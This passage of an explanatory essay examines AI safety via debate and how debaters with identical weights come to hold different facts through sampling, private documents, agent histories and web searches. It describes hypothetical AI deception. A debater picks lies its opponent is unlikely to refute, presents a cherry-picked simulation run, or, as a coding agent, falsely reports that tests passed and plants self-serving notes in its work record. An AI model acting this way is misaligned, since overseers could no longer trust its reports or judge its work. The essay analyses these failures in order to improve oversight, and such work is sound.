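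In the new protocol, a prover breaks its claim into smaller claims and an estimator gives each a probability of being true. The prover then picks one of these claims and bets that its probability is too high or too low. Suppose one of ten claims is false, neither side knows which, and the estimator gives each a 0.9 chance of being true. If the prover picks a claim at random and bets that 0.9 is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 once in ten, so the estimator breaks even on average without knowing which claim is false.

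Now suppose the prover knows from private information which claim is false. It picks that claim, bets that the probability is too high, and gains 0.9 when human judgement settles the matter. It earns this reward whether or not its original answer was true. This undermines one intended use of the protocol, in which developers use the prover's average reward to check whether training has produced honest answers.

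The theorem rules out such an advantage by letting the estimator consult the prover's own strategy at every step of its calculation. The estimator needs only moderately more computation than the prover, provided that each claim splits into a small number of parts. Both work from the same input. If the prover's behaviour also depended on a mailbox outside this input, a copy without the mailbox would follow a different strategy, and the theorem would no longer limit what the prover could gain.

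The theorem also requires the prover's argument to be stable, meaning that small errors in the individual claims rarely overturn the conclusion. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects the first version's definition of stability.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) requires even less knowledge from the opponent. Suppose a debater claims that most of the 99 papers on a topic support a conclusion, and lists 66 that do. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support the conclusion, so at least 17 of the 66 entries are wrong. An opponent that doesn't know which entries are wrong can pick one at random and have about a one in four chance of finding a wrong one.

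The debate may have several levels, because the claim about a single paper can rest on further claims. If the chance of finding the false claim is one in four at each of three levels, a single debate has a 1/64 chance of finding a false statement at the bottom, and the judge would need about 293 repetitions to catch a lie 99% of the time. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it can use human judgement only by asking questions.

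This protocol tolerates private facts better than the other two because a debater's opponent doesn't need to know which claim is false. It works only if the judge can check whichever claim comes up and the opponent can tell whether the list is complete. Otherwise, a debater who alone had seen the search results could list only the favourable papers, each of which would pass inspection.

Debate is also harder when a single fact can decide the answer. If a trip is possible only when twenty conditions all hold, one late passport makes it impossible, but checking one condition at random finds the false one only one time in twenty. Li and colleagues' protocol lets the opponent reject such an argument outright if its fragility exceeds a limit set in advance. The limit protects the judge from a hidden falsehood, but an honest debater also loses when all twenty conditions hold and it has no sturdier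 argument to offer.

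## Same weights, different samples

Most of the theorems assume that both debaters start with the same facts. Two copies of a language model can read the same question and still end up with different facts, because they generate text partly at random.

### How identical copies come to differ

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. It computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software that runs it picks one at random according to those probabilities. The software adds that token to the context, and the model computes new probabilities for the next one. A higher setting of a parameter called temperature gives unlikely tokens a better chance, and at temperature 0 the software always picks the most probable token.

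One early sampling choice can change the rest of a debater's reasoning. Suppose a traveller's passport expires in four months, and Alice is privately working out what might be wrong with a trip to Bali. If she starts with the weather, she may consider only the rainy season. If she starts with paperwork, she will probably reach the rule that Indonesia admits only visitors whose passports are valid for at least six more months. Both copies of the model learned this rule in training, but it may not come up in a given run.

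Research cited in *Same Feedback, Different Answer* (2026) has found that even temperature 0 does not guarantee identical text. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, as relayed by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), explains that providers process many users' requests together in batches, whose size varies with demand and slightly changes the results of the calculation. The company also published code that removes this effect. But opposing debaters have different instructions, so they would write different text even if every run were repeatable.

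Several groups have measured how often two runs of one model give the same answer. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) sent each question in a logic task twice, with the same wording and settings. In *Cards Against LLMs* (2026), models picked the card that best completed a joke. Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi (2026), in *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases*, sampled three answers at temperature 0.7 to each of 300 multi-step factual questions. Llama 3.1 8B gave the same answer all three times on 127 questions, two matching answers on 99, and three different answers on 74. The table converts those counts into the share of matching pairs so that they can be compared with the other tests.

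| Task | Model | Two runs give the same answer |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | GPT-4.1 | 96.4% |
| Logic | GPT-5 | 93.7% |
| Logic | GPT-5-mini | 75.1% |
| Logic | Qwen3.5-9B | 64.8% |
| Choosing the funniest card | Grok | 63.3% |
| Choosing the funniest card | GPT | 49.5% |
| Multi-step factual questions | Llama 3.1 8B | 53% |
| Multi-step factual questions | Ministral 3 8B | 45% |

Larger models usually give more consistent answers. In *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025) asked models each multiple-choice question ten times. At low temperature, models with 2 to 8 billion parameters typically answered 50% to 80% of the questions consistently, and models with 50 to 80 billion were much more consistent. In the logic task, rewording a question without changing its meaning lowered agreement by another 6 to 11 points. Rewording is closer than exact repetition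 to the situation of two debaters with different prompts.

These tests compare final answers, so they measure recall only indirectly. Two runs can reach the same answer from different facts, and a debater may need a fact that only the other run used.

### When only one copy recalls the fact

Suppose each attempt to think of problems with Bali recalls the six-month rule with probability *r*. A copy that makes *n* attempts misses the rule every time with probability (1 − *r*)ⁿ, so it finds the rule with probability 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ. If the other copy makes *m* attempts, the probability that the first finds the rule and the second misses it is

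(1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ)(1 − *r*)ᵐ.

With *r* = 0.05 and 20 attempts each, this probability is 0.64 × 0.36, or about 0.23. The probability that only the second copy finds the rule is the same, so exactly one of them finds it 46% of the time. Both find it 41% of the time, and neither does 13% of the time.

When both sides make the same number of attempts, the probability that a particular copy alone finds the fact is at most 1/4. This maximum occurs when each copy has an even chance of finding the fact. Facts that come up in nearly every attempt, or in almost none, are rarely known to just one copy.

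The formula assumes that attempts are independent, but attempts within one stretch of reasoning are not, because the model's earlier ideas become part of its input and it may keep returning to them. Twenty such attempts could be equivalent to far fewer than twenty independent ones.

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, show how widely recall can vary. They asked Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels, and sampled 1,000 answers to each question at temperature 1. On average, at least one sample was right for 44% of the questions, but a randomly chosen sample was right for only 13%. For questions with at least one right sample, a randomly chosen sample was therefore right about 30% of the time.

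One question was which company produces the Volvo B58. The B58 is a Volvo bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name, and Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" only 0.012. At that rate, if two copies each answered 20 times, there would be a 17% chance that the first answered "Volvo" at least once and the second never did.

Gekhman and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell right answers from wrong ones using the model's internal activations. For 9% of the questions (7.2% by a stricter count), it ranked the correct answer above every wrong one, although none of the 1,000 samples contained the correct answer. The information was apparently in the model, but sampling didn't produce it. Facts like these seldom give one copy an advantage over the other, because neither is likely to recall them. With *r* = 0.001 and 20 attempts each, the formula gives only 2%.

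### Whether the luck averages out

Both copies are equally likely to miss a fact, so the effect might seem to be noise. Each debater would wrongly lose some debates and win others, and these errors would average out over thousands of training debates.

Luck in recall evens out between the two copies, but not between true and false claims. Suppose Bob says that any unexpired passport is good enough for Bali. Alice can refute him if she recalls the six-month validity rule. If she doesn't, the false claim stands even if Bob recalls the rule, because he keeps quiet about it. If Alice has a probability *r* = 0.05 of recalling the rule on each attempt, she still has no refutation after 20 attempts 36% of the time.

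The averaging argument does work against a debater that lies indiscriminately. With the earlier illustrative numbers for the judge, lying stops being worthwhile once the opponent knows the refuting fact about 49% of the time. Fourteen attempts at *r* = 0.05 are enough to reach that rate. Training would then discourage the lie on average, even though it often succeeds.

But a liar can choose what to lie about. Suppose ten facts could each refute a different convenient lie, each fact has a 1% chance of being recalled per attempt (*r* = 0.01), and both debaters make 20 attempts at each. Bob has an 87% chance of recalling at least one of the ten. Alice has an 82% chance of missing any particular one, so Bob can pick a fact he has recalled, tell the lie it would refute, and usually not be caught. If past debates have rewarded lying about obscure subjects, he may not need to recall the fact himself.

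Recall fails in predictable places. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models, including GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Pro, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could usually supply it when given the original passage leading up to it. They counted it as known if the model was right in most of eight attempts at each of four questions, two of which asked for the relation in reverse. For example, a direct question might ask where Oasis played its first show, and a reverse question might ask which band played its first show at that club.

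GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but they failed to recall about a quarter to a third of them without step-by-step reasoning and 11% to 12% with it. Gemini-3-Pro recalled 84.6% of the stored facts from popular pages and 63.3% from rarely read ones. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% on direct questions and 74% on reverse ones. A model that fails this test on a fact may still recall it in some attempts, so the figures show which facts are unreliable, not how often an opponent would miss them.

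Identical weights make it easier for Bob to choose a target. His attempts come from the same probability distribution as Alice's, so if he found the rule only after a long search, she probably needs one too. If the debaters had been trained differently, his own memory would be a less accurate guide to hers. But his estimate of *r* is rough after only a few attempts. If he recalls a fact once in 20 tries, *r* could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1% to 25%, and at 25% Alice is almost certain to find it. He needs many more private attempts, or many training debates, to tell which lies are safe.

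### Whether hearing the lie prompts recall

Bob's claim directs Alice's attention to passports, so she doesn't have to think of the rule unprompted. If hearing the claim raised *r* from 0.05 to 0.15, her chance of missing the rule in 20 attempts would fall from 36% to 4%. Recognising a false statement may also be easier than producing the true one.

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, tested this by training eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease. The models learned to judge proposed answers before they could produce the answers themselves. When training moved on to unrelated facts, the ability to judge answers also lasted longer than the ability to produce them. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 showed a similar gap on share prices and basketball scores. The test required models to reject altered values as well as accept correct ones,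 which is close to what Alice has to do.

Calderon and colleagues found the same advantage with multiple-choice questions, where reverse questions were no harder than direct ones. In a debate between two stated answers, the debaters can also see the correct answer from the start, although they may not see the facts that support it. *UQ* (2025) reports that models' ability to check other models' answers to hard questions grows faster than their ability to answer the questions, though the trend is noisy and the best answerer is not always the best checker.

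A false claim is a poor prompt for recalling the truth, however. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (Sok, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 open models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families by giving them the first token of the correct answer. In every model, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on English questions whose answers had two or more tokens. In checks on Llama 3.1, a plausible wrong token lowered accuracy. On questions where the model had not considered the right first token, Llama 3.1 8B changed its answer 74% of the time when given that token and 78% when given a wrong one. It continued the right token more confidently in about two thirds of cases, so it had some ability to recognise the truth, but a lying debater would supply only the wrong prompt.

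Outdated claims are even harder to reject. After Davidson and colleagues changed an invented fact and trained the models on the new version, the models gave the new answer when asked but accepted both versions as correct. If Indonesia had once required only three months, Alice might accept the old rule when Bob stated it.

Because Alice is a copy of Bob, she is checking text that her own weights could have written, and how well models do this varies by task and by model. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) asked ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, to write something to a specification and then judge whether it met the specification. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models averaged 0.89 when checking their own examples of a concept and 0.58 when checking right answers that they had deliberately supported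 with bad reasoning. On the second test, the older GPT-4o scored 1.00 and the newer GPT-5 scored −0.05.

Even if Alice recognises the claim is false, she still has to recall the six-month rule to give the judge something to check. Bob can also prepare for her reply by privately asking himself what is wrong with his own claim. If he rarely recalls the rule when he does this, Alice will probably find it just as hard to recall.

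### More attempts for the side that answers

The most direct remedy is to let a debater make more attempts at replying to a claim. The table shows how the chance of missing the refuting fact falls with more attempts.

| Chance of recall per attempt (*r*) | Missed in 20 attempts | Missed in 100 attempts | Attempts needed for a 95% chance of recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 36% | 0.6% | 59 |
| 0.01 | 82% | 37% | 299 |
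| 0.001 | 98% | 90% | 2,995 |

If Alice makes five times as many attempts as Bob, the chance that only Bob recalls a given fact is at most 6.7%, instead of 25%. The chance is highest when *r* is about 0.009, and at that *r* Alice still misses about 40% of the facts Bob recalls. Extra attempts therefore give a selective liar fewer opportunities, but the remaining ones can still be good.

Sok and colleagues found that 16 attempts with step-by-step reasoning produced at least one correct answer for 59% of the questions that Llama 3.1 8B had first got wrong, and for 47% of those the 70B model had got wrong. But Alice also has to know which attempt is right. Gekhman and colleagues found the right answer among the 1,000 samples for 44% of questions, but the most common answer was right for only 22%. Using their classifier to choose raised this to just 24%. Longer reasoning may help with both problems.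 Calderon and colleagues found that, in models designed for it, longer reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the stored facts the models had failed to recall directly and made their correct answers more consistent.

The extra attempts can't go only to the honest debater, because the judge doesn't know which one that is. A dishonest debater replying to a true claim gets them too, and can use them to look for a more persuasive objection.

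Another remedy is to run the recall attempts before assigning sides and give both debaters the same notes. For a fact with *r* = 0.05, pooling 40 attempts gives both debaters the fact 87% of the time and leaves both without it the other 13%. This removes the 46% of cases in which only one debater would have had it. Each debater can still recall facts later in private, which the other could see only by reading its reasoning. The notes can also help a liar choose what to lie about, because the opponent may not have a fact that is missing from them.

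### Random outcomes that a debater chooses

A separate problem arises when the debate is about a random process. Irving and colleagues raised it in 2018 for simulations. If a simulation has no randomness, debaters can use the same halving method as for the count of primes, until the judge has only one step to check.

Suppose the debate depends on how high a river will be in 1,000 hours. Both debaters accept a model in which the river rises or falls by one millimetre each hour with equal probability. Bob presents a run with 600 rises and 400 falls, which leaves the river 200 millimetres higher. Each step had a probability of 1/2, so the judge finds nothing wrong with any of them, but the chance of at least 600 rises is less than one in a billion. Alice can see every step and knows everything Bob knows, but she has no false step to point to.

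In this example Alice could win by counting the rises. Irving and colleagues note that an honest debater can sometimes find a measure like this that behaves implausibly, but they doubt that one always exists. Alice could also present a different run in which the river barely changes, to show that single runs cannot settle the question. But Bob could use the same reply against a reasonable run.

Bob doesn't have to invent the outcomes. If he privately runs the simulation 300 times, he has a 95% chance of seeing a given 1-in-100 result at least once, and he can present that run as the only one.

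Random numbers that neither side controls would prevent this. Simulation programs usually generate randomness from a starting number called a seed, and the same seed always produces the same outcomes. Irving and colleagues point out that including the seed in the question makes the simulation deterministic, so the halving method works again. The judge could draw the seed once both debaters have agreed on the program. Otherwise Bob could adjust the program until the known seed gave the result he wanted.

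A fair seed can still produce an unusual run, so the judge would need many seeds. With 400, an estimated probability has a standard error of at most 2.5 percentage points. If Bob misreports the total, finding a run he misreported takes about nine halvings, and finding the false step within that run takes ten more. Irving and colleagues warn that any question about an average over many cases requires lengthening the debate in this way.

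They also thought debaters probably could not learn to play the game with a fixed seed, especially if the simulated process is chaotic, meaning that tiny changes grow into large ones. They left open the question of a more natural protocol. The objection is strongest when the debater simulates the process in its own reasoning, because a debater that can run the program does not have to predict its result. If the simulator is a language model, such as one predicting how two negotiators will respond to each other, a seed fixes the outcome only if the model's calculations repeat exactly. A change in batch size could alter the result and make an honest report look false when the judge reruns the step.

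## Documents and histories given to only one debater

Two copies of a model can also start a debate with different material. A copy can't recall a document it never received, however many times it tries.

Two debaters may know different things because their instructions contain different information. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recorded what each judge believed beforehand and kept this from both debaters. A debater that had seen it could have aimed its case at the judge's misconceptions. One debater may also have documents the other has never read, such as a contract, a medical file, or an assistant's stored notes from earlier sessions with the same user. The gap in knowledge is probably widest when the debate is about work that one debater has just finished as an agent, meaning a model that carries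 out a long task by itself with software tools.

### An author against a fresh copy

Suppose Bob, a coding agent, has spent four hours speeding up a shop's checkout program, and the judge has to decide whether to accept his change. Alice, a fresh copy of the same model, receives the task and the diff, a list of the forty lines Bob added or removed.

If Bob's new code contains an obvious mistake, Alice can find it as easily as he can. If the mistake depends on another file that uses the new code, she also needs the rest of the codebase. But some of what Bob knows isn't in the code at all. While he was working, he ran the tests 200 times, and in four runs the program charged a customer twice. He never found the cause. He now tells the judge that the tests passed every time, and Alice has no evidence to contradict him.

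Even if she were allowed to run the tests during the debate, she could easily miss the fault. If it appears in 2% of runs, there is a 67% chance that twenty runs will all pass, and she would need 149 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Unlike Bob, she doesn't know that the fault exists, so she has no particular reason to keep running them.

An honest author can also lose the debate. Suppose Bob added a half-second delay because the payment company's server was rejecting requests that arrived too quickly. The delay looks pointless in the diff, and Alice sincerely calls it a mistake. Bob is right, but the judge hears two plausible accounts and can't check either.

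Coding agents could make false claims about testing that their diffs would not reveal. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that seven coding models followed only 6.2% to 13.6% of their editing turns with a recognised checking command before the next edit or the end of the run. An agent that claimed to have tested each change would usually have been wrong.

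In *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory*, Luo, Gao and colleagues (2026) measured how much seeing the author's history helps a reviewer. Their reviewer, GPT-5.6 Sol, examined 339 changes that agents had written for 113 programming tasks. It always had the diff and the codebase, and in some conditions it also had the full record of the author's work. GPT-5.6 Sol had written a third of the changes, so in those cases the author and the reviewer had the same weights, like Bob and Alice.

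The reviews were scored against 882 comments that a model generated by comparing each change with a reference solution. On average, the reviewer raised 23.03% of those points without the record and 25.87% with it. The record helped in four of the six combinations of author and review software.

In one case, a reviewer found a defect by testing a claim it had read in the agent's history. The agent was extending cattrs, a Python library that converts raw data into structured objects. Developers can register their own function, called a hook, for the library to use on a particular kind of object. The agent added a second method of conversion and wrote in a working message that the new method would still use these hooks. The reviewer tested this by registering a hook that always returned 999. The new method returned 1, so it had bypassed the hook. A reviewer with only the diff could also have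 found the defect, but it would have had to think of checking hooks on its own.

A model wrote the reference comments from the task and two versions of the code, so they could not include a fact like Bob's four failed runs. The small average gain therefore concerns faults in the code. The record might matter much more for claims about how the work was done.

### What each debater saw in the main experiments

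The reviewer in that study faced no opponent. The best-known debate experiments do have opponents, but they give both debaters a document that they withhold from the judge. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) calls this arrangement an information-asymmetric debate, a name that could wrongly suggest that the debaters have different information.

The debaters' extra knowledge is a proxy for greater ability, as in the 2018 experiment with handwritten digits. The proxy is imperfect. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out that future systems may also exceed their judges in reasoning and persuasion.

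In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, the stories averaged 27,700 characters and each debater could quote up to 250 characters per turn, so a round revealed at most about 1.8% of the text. Judges had almost no other information, and in 91% of debates they began with between 45% and 55% confidence in either answer. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate did no better than consultancy.

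*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) describes the test with Anthropic researchers that Quanta Magazine reported. The two debaters had nearly identical instructions, and a tool marked each quotation as verified if it matched the text. Each debater also had a scratchpad for private reasoning, and the contents of these scratchpads were the main information that one debater had and the other did not.

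Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind extended the method to nine sets of questions in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024). Three sets came with an article that the debaters could read and the judge could not. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic and questions about images, everyone saw the same material, and the judge was usually a weaker model than the debaters.

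Carro and colleagues used no source text. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposing statements about little-known scientific and technological developments, using what they had learned in training. The judges were either people without expertise in the subject or other language models.

| Experiment | Debater A | Debater B | Judge | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues (2023) | Whole story | Whole story | Arguments and verified quotations | 84% with debate, 74% with consultancy |
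| Khan and colleagues (2024) | Whole story | Whole story | Arguments and marked quotations | Model judges: 76% with debate, 54% with consultancy, 48% unaided. Human judges: 88%, 78% and 60% |
| Kenton and colleagues (2024), with an article | Whole article | Whole article | Arguments and checked quotations | Higher than unaided, lower than after reading the article |
| Kenton and colleagues (2024), without an article | Question and any image | Question and any image | Question, any image and arguments | Little or no gain over answering unaided |
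| Carro and colleagues (2026) | Two statements, no source text | Two statements, no source text | The same statements and the arguments | Human judges: 41.3% before debate, 57.6% after. Model judges: mixed |

Among the model judges in the last row, GPT-5.2 rose from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading the debates, while the much smaller Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

In every row, the two debaters had the same source material, so these studies, like the 2018 pixel experiment, can't show how far a judge's accuracy would fall if the honest debater had missed part of it. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), the debaters also share a fixed pool of evidence, which each uses to accuse a different suspect.

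Six searches of the preprint server arXiv on 4 December 2026 found no experiment in which opposing debaters with unequal inputs argued before a weaker judge. The searches did not cover the wider web, so such an experiment may exist elsewhere.

Researchers could easily adapt the story debates for such an experiment by giving one debater the whole story and the other only half. They could then compare the judge's accuracy when the honest debater is missing text and when the dishonest debater is. If the honesty argument depends on shared knowledge, accuracy should fall much more when the honest debater has only half the story.

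Experiments that withhold text from a debater would need to separate two effects. A debater with half a story has less evidence for its own answer and less to refute its opponent with. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that judges did just as well after one-turn debates, in which neither side could reply, as after two-turn debates. At least in that setting, seeing evidence from both sides seems to have helped the judge more than refutation did. Running each experiment with and without replies would show whether the missing text affects a debater's own case or its refutations.

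### Cooperating agents with different facts

The nearest evidence comes from groups of language models trying to reach a decision together. Psychologists study this problem with hidden-profile tasks, in which the facts everyone shares favour a wrong answer and each member also holds facts the others lack. The group can find the right answer only by pooling what its members know. *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (2026) cites an analysis of 65 studies, which found that human groups discussed shared facts substantially more than unique ones and solved far fewer of these tasks than groups whose members had all the facts from the start.

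*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) introduces HiddenBench, a collection of 65 such tasks. In one, four agents must choose whether to evacuate people to a town beyond a tunnel, a city beyond a bridge, or a hill with a driveway. The facts they share make the hill look worst. One agent also knows that the river is just below the bridge, another that a dam upstream is about to release water, a third that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth that a fire is blocking the truck. Together, these four facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel.

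Across 15 models, groups whose members each had only part of the information chose correctly 30.1% of the time after discussion, while single agents with all the facts did so 80.7% of the time. The best model, Gemini-2.5-Pro, reached 67.1% in groups, 31 points below its score with complete information.

To find out what was going wrong, the researchers changed how the agents communicated on 18 of the tasks.

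| How the agents shared facts | GPT-4.1 | Gemini-2.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| A further agent summarised each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Each agent gave one or two facts per round and a reason against the leading answer | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Each agent's first message contained everything it knew | 92.6% | 98.2% |

The agents could evidently use the missing facts once they had them, but they seldom mentioned these facts in ordinary discussion. Telling GPT-4.1 groups to share all their information doubled their usual score on three tasks, but only to 46.7%.

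The low scores result partly from how the researchers chose the tasks. For the 57 model-generated tasks, they kept only those that GPT-4.1 agents got right at least 80% of the time when given all the facts and at most 20% of the time when given only their own share. The scores therefore show what happens when a private fact is decisive, and most differences between two debaters' files would matter less.

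These numbers are hard to apply to debate because the agents wanted the same outcome and had no reason to hide the facts they failed to mention. Bob does have a reason to hide his four failed runs, so asking him to share them would presumably work even less well. *BASIS* (2026) notes that agents may disagree simply because they have different information, so a disagreement in HiddenBench doesn't suggest that anyone is lying.

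But opposition could also help. Cooperating agents often settled on the wrong answer too early, and two debaters who must defend different answers can't do this in the same way. A debater also has a strong incentive to reveal a private fact that favours its own side. Li and colleagues tested a related idea by telling some agents to dissent. On the three tasks, one dissenter in a group of four raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23.3% to 49.2% but cut Gemini-2.5-Flash's from 88.9% to 30.6%. Unlike debaters, these dissenters had no assigned answer to defend, and the group made the decision instead of a judge.

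*Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) uses a design that comes closer to debate. Each agent receives search results that all the agents have, plus documents that only it has found. In every round, it states its real estimate privately, publishes an answer to the group, and may share one of its documents. With opposing rewards and a separate judge, the same design could test what a debater reveals when it is free to withhold documents.

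Asking another agent a question works well when that agent will answer honestly. Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, gave one agent an error code and another a service manual with 16 or 64 entries. Under a tight limit on message length, the pair answered all 100 cases correctly when the first agent began by stating its code, and 74 when the second had to send entries without knowing which one mattered. Alice has no equivalent of the error code, so she would have to guess that the tests sometimes failed before she could ask about it, and Bob could then lie.

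Chu and Shen also show why debaters would need to exchange facts instead of opinions. If one agent knows which of two equally likely connectors a customer ordered, and another knows which one arrived, each correctly puts the chance of a match at 50%. They learn nothing by exchanging those estimates, but they would know whether the connectors match if they exchanged the connector types. In a fuller version of this task, combining the agents' probabilities gave 44 right answers out of 60, and passing on the underlying facts gave all 60.

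### Giving both debaters the full record

Forced disclosure worked well for cooperating agents, so an obvious step is to give Alice the whole record of Bob's work. The software that runs Bob would have to supply it, because Bob could leave out failed runs. The judge wouldn't need to read all of it. Alice could quote a test result from the record, and a tool like the one used by Khan and colleagues could confirm that the quote is there, which would make the result hard for Bob to deny.

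If the record runs to 200,000 tokens and both debaters read it before each of three turns, the debate processes 1.2 million tokens of history, unless the software can store the results of the first reading. Reviews cost less than this suggests in tests by Zhang and colleagues, where a separate critic model with a fresh context examined each finished task and the agent then revised its work. Compared with working without a critic, this cost 13% to 25% more on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, and at most 4% more on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repairs. However, those figures cover a single review, and some of the critics saw only the changes.

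More history did not always make the critic more useful. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of review added to the agents' average accuracy.

| Critic's instructions | Critic saw | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the task's requirements | Changes only | +6.9 | +6.6 |
| Check the task's requirements | Changes and record | +9.5 | +3.9 |
| Also check the agent's claims | Changes only | +5.9 | +5.1 |
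| Also check the agent's claims | Changes and record | +8.4 | +6.1 |

On a third set of tasks, involving games and other visual work, human raters preferred the results when the critic had seen only the changes. This may be because a critic who reads the author's account begins to share its assumptions. A debater rewarded for finding fault might resist this better than the critic in these tests, which was cooperative. The critic was also a different model from the agents whose work it checked.

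Important details can be hard to find in a long record. Luo and colleagues found that the reviewer did better with a reorganised record than with the full one. A version built around the agent's messages raised the share of expected points the reviewer found to 29.03%. A map linking observations to evidence in the record raised it to 30.35%, but used more tokens. Selecting from a record is risky, however, when an opponent wrote it. Bob's failed runs would appear in the output of his test commands, but a version that kept only his messages would omit them unless he had mentioned them.

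A model can make mistakes even when a short message contains all the information it needs. Chu and Shen gave a model a complete table of 1,024 entries, compressed to fit within 256 tokens, and asked for one entry. It answered correctly in 22 of 25 cases, and in all 25 when they allowed it eight times as much reasoning. In the human debates by Michael and colleagues, too, honest debaters who had the entire story sometimes missed the passage they needed.

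Some things Bob knows will never be in the record. Luo and colleagues list its contents as the user's request, the agent's messages, its tool commands and their output. The record omits reasoning that the agent did not put into a message, and anything the agent learned before the recording began, such as an instruction stored from last month's session. Showing the unrecorded reasoning to an opponent is a separate proposal with its own difficulties.

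The record may also contain false claims, like the message about cattrs hooks. If training rewards Bob for winning debates about his own work, it will also reward him for writing messages during the task that help him later. Software that checks code changes can partly guard against this. The system described in *Independent Patch Verification for Coding Agents with a Bidirectional Reconstruct-and-Verify Framework* (2026) uses the author's record to clarify an ambiguous change, but relies on the code when the two conflict. That works when the code can show whether a claim is true. But if Bob wrote during the task that the shop's owner had agreed in an earlier conversation to leave out a feature, Alice can read his message but can't tell whether it is true without seeing that conversation.

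## Search results and tool outputs obtained during a debate

Sharing every document and history gives the debaters the same information only at the start of the debate. If they can search the web or run programs between turns, they keep learning new facts, so two copies with the same weights, files and tools can come to know different things within minutes.

### Following one search

Suppose Alice and Bob are debating whether a traveller should fly to Bali next week. A volcano near the island has just begun to erupt, but neither debater knows this yet. Both use the same search engine.

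The debaters' searches can diverge as soon as they word their queries. Models sample queries like any other text, and Hydari and Iqbal (2026) point out in *The Token Not Taken* that a small difference in sampling can lead to a different query. Alice might search for "Bali flights next week" and Bob for "Bali travel warnings". In *RE-Searcher*, Fu, Mei and colleagues (2025) tested how much small wording changes affect search results by swapping one word of a query for a synonym, or adding or deleting a keyword. The new results often scored below 0.6 for similarity to the old ones, where 1 is a perfect match.

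The engine then ranks the pages, and the debater sees only the top of the list. If the tool returns three results, the debater won't see a notice about the eruption that ranks fourth. The time of the search matters too, because the airport could close between Bob's search at nine and Alice's at noon. Bosse, Evans and colleagues (2025) reported in *Deep Research Bench* that no earlier direct evaluation of web research agents had controlled for the constantly changing web.

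Even if both debaters open the same page, they may take different facts from it, since agents usually condense long pages into notes. These differences can arise by chance, but debaters also choose what to quote. Bob can read about the volcanic ash and quote only the sentence that says the beaches are open.

These small differences can lead to almost completely different evidence. Pykälä and Kaski (2026), in *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System*, gave Google's Deep Research agent the same open-ended question about cybersecurity ten times. They measured the overlap between two reports as the number of pages both cited divided by the number either cited, and the median was just over 0.01. A typical report cited 79 pages, so two reports would share only one or two. The overlap in the organisations, products and other named things they mentioned was higher,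 at 0.12.

Different pages can support the same claim, so the reports may have shared more facts than sources. The test also covered only one system and one broad question, and a narrower question might produce more overlap. But the test suggests that Alice will often not have read the pages Bob cites.

*Evaluating Stochasticity in Deep Research Agents* (Zhai, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2026) examined which steps cause such differences. The researchers kept the search engine's results fixed and raised the sampling temperature for one step at a time. Randomness in the early steps, and in how the agent reasoned about its findings, contributed most to the variation in the final reports. Each query depends on what the agent has already found, so if Alice's first search misses the eruption, her next nine may all be about fares and hotels.

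### Quotations, repeatable runs and one-time observations

Alice can sometimes contest a result she didn't obtain herself, depending on what kind of result it is.

Suppose Bob quotes a line from the airline's fare rules that lets passengers get a refund up to a day before departure. Alice has never read the rules, but she can open them now and quote the next line, which excludes discounted tickets. The judge can confirm both quotations with a tool like the one Khan and colleagues used for stories. This works only if both debaters see the same version. If Bob quotes a live web page, the software has to save a copy when he reads it, because the airline may change the text before Alice looks.

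A debater can reproduce an opponent's result from running a program. Suppose Alice and Bob are debating a shop's checkout program, and Bob reports that he has just run the payment test and it passed. Alice can have the software run the same test on the same version of the code. If the test fails, the judge sees the failure, even if Alice knew nothing that Bob knew.

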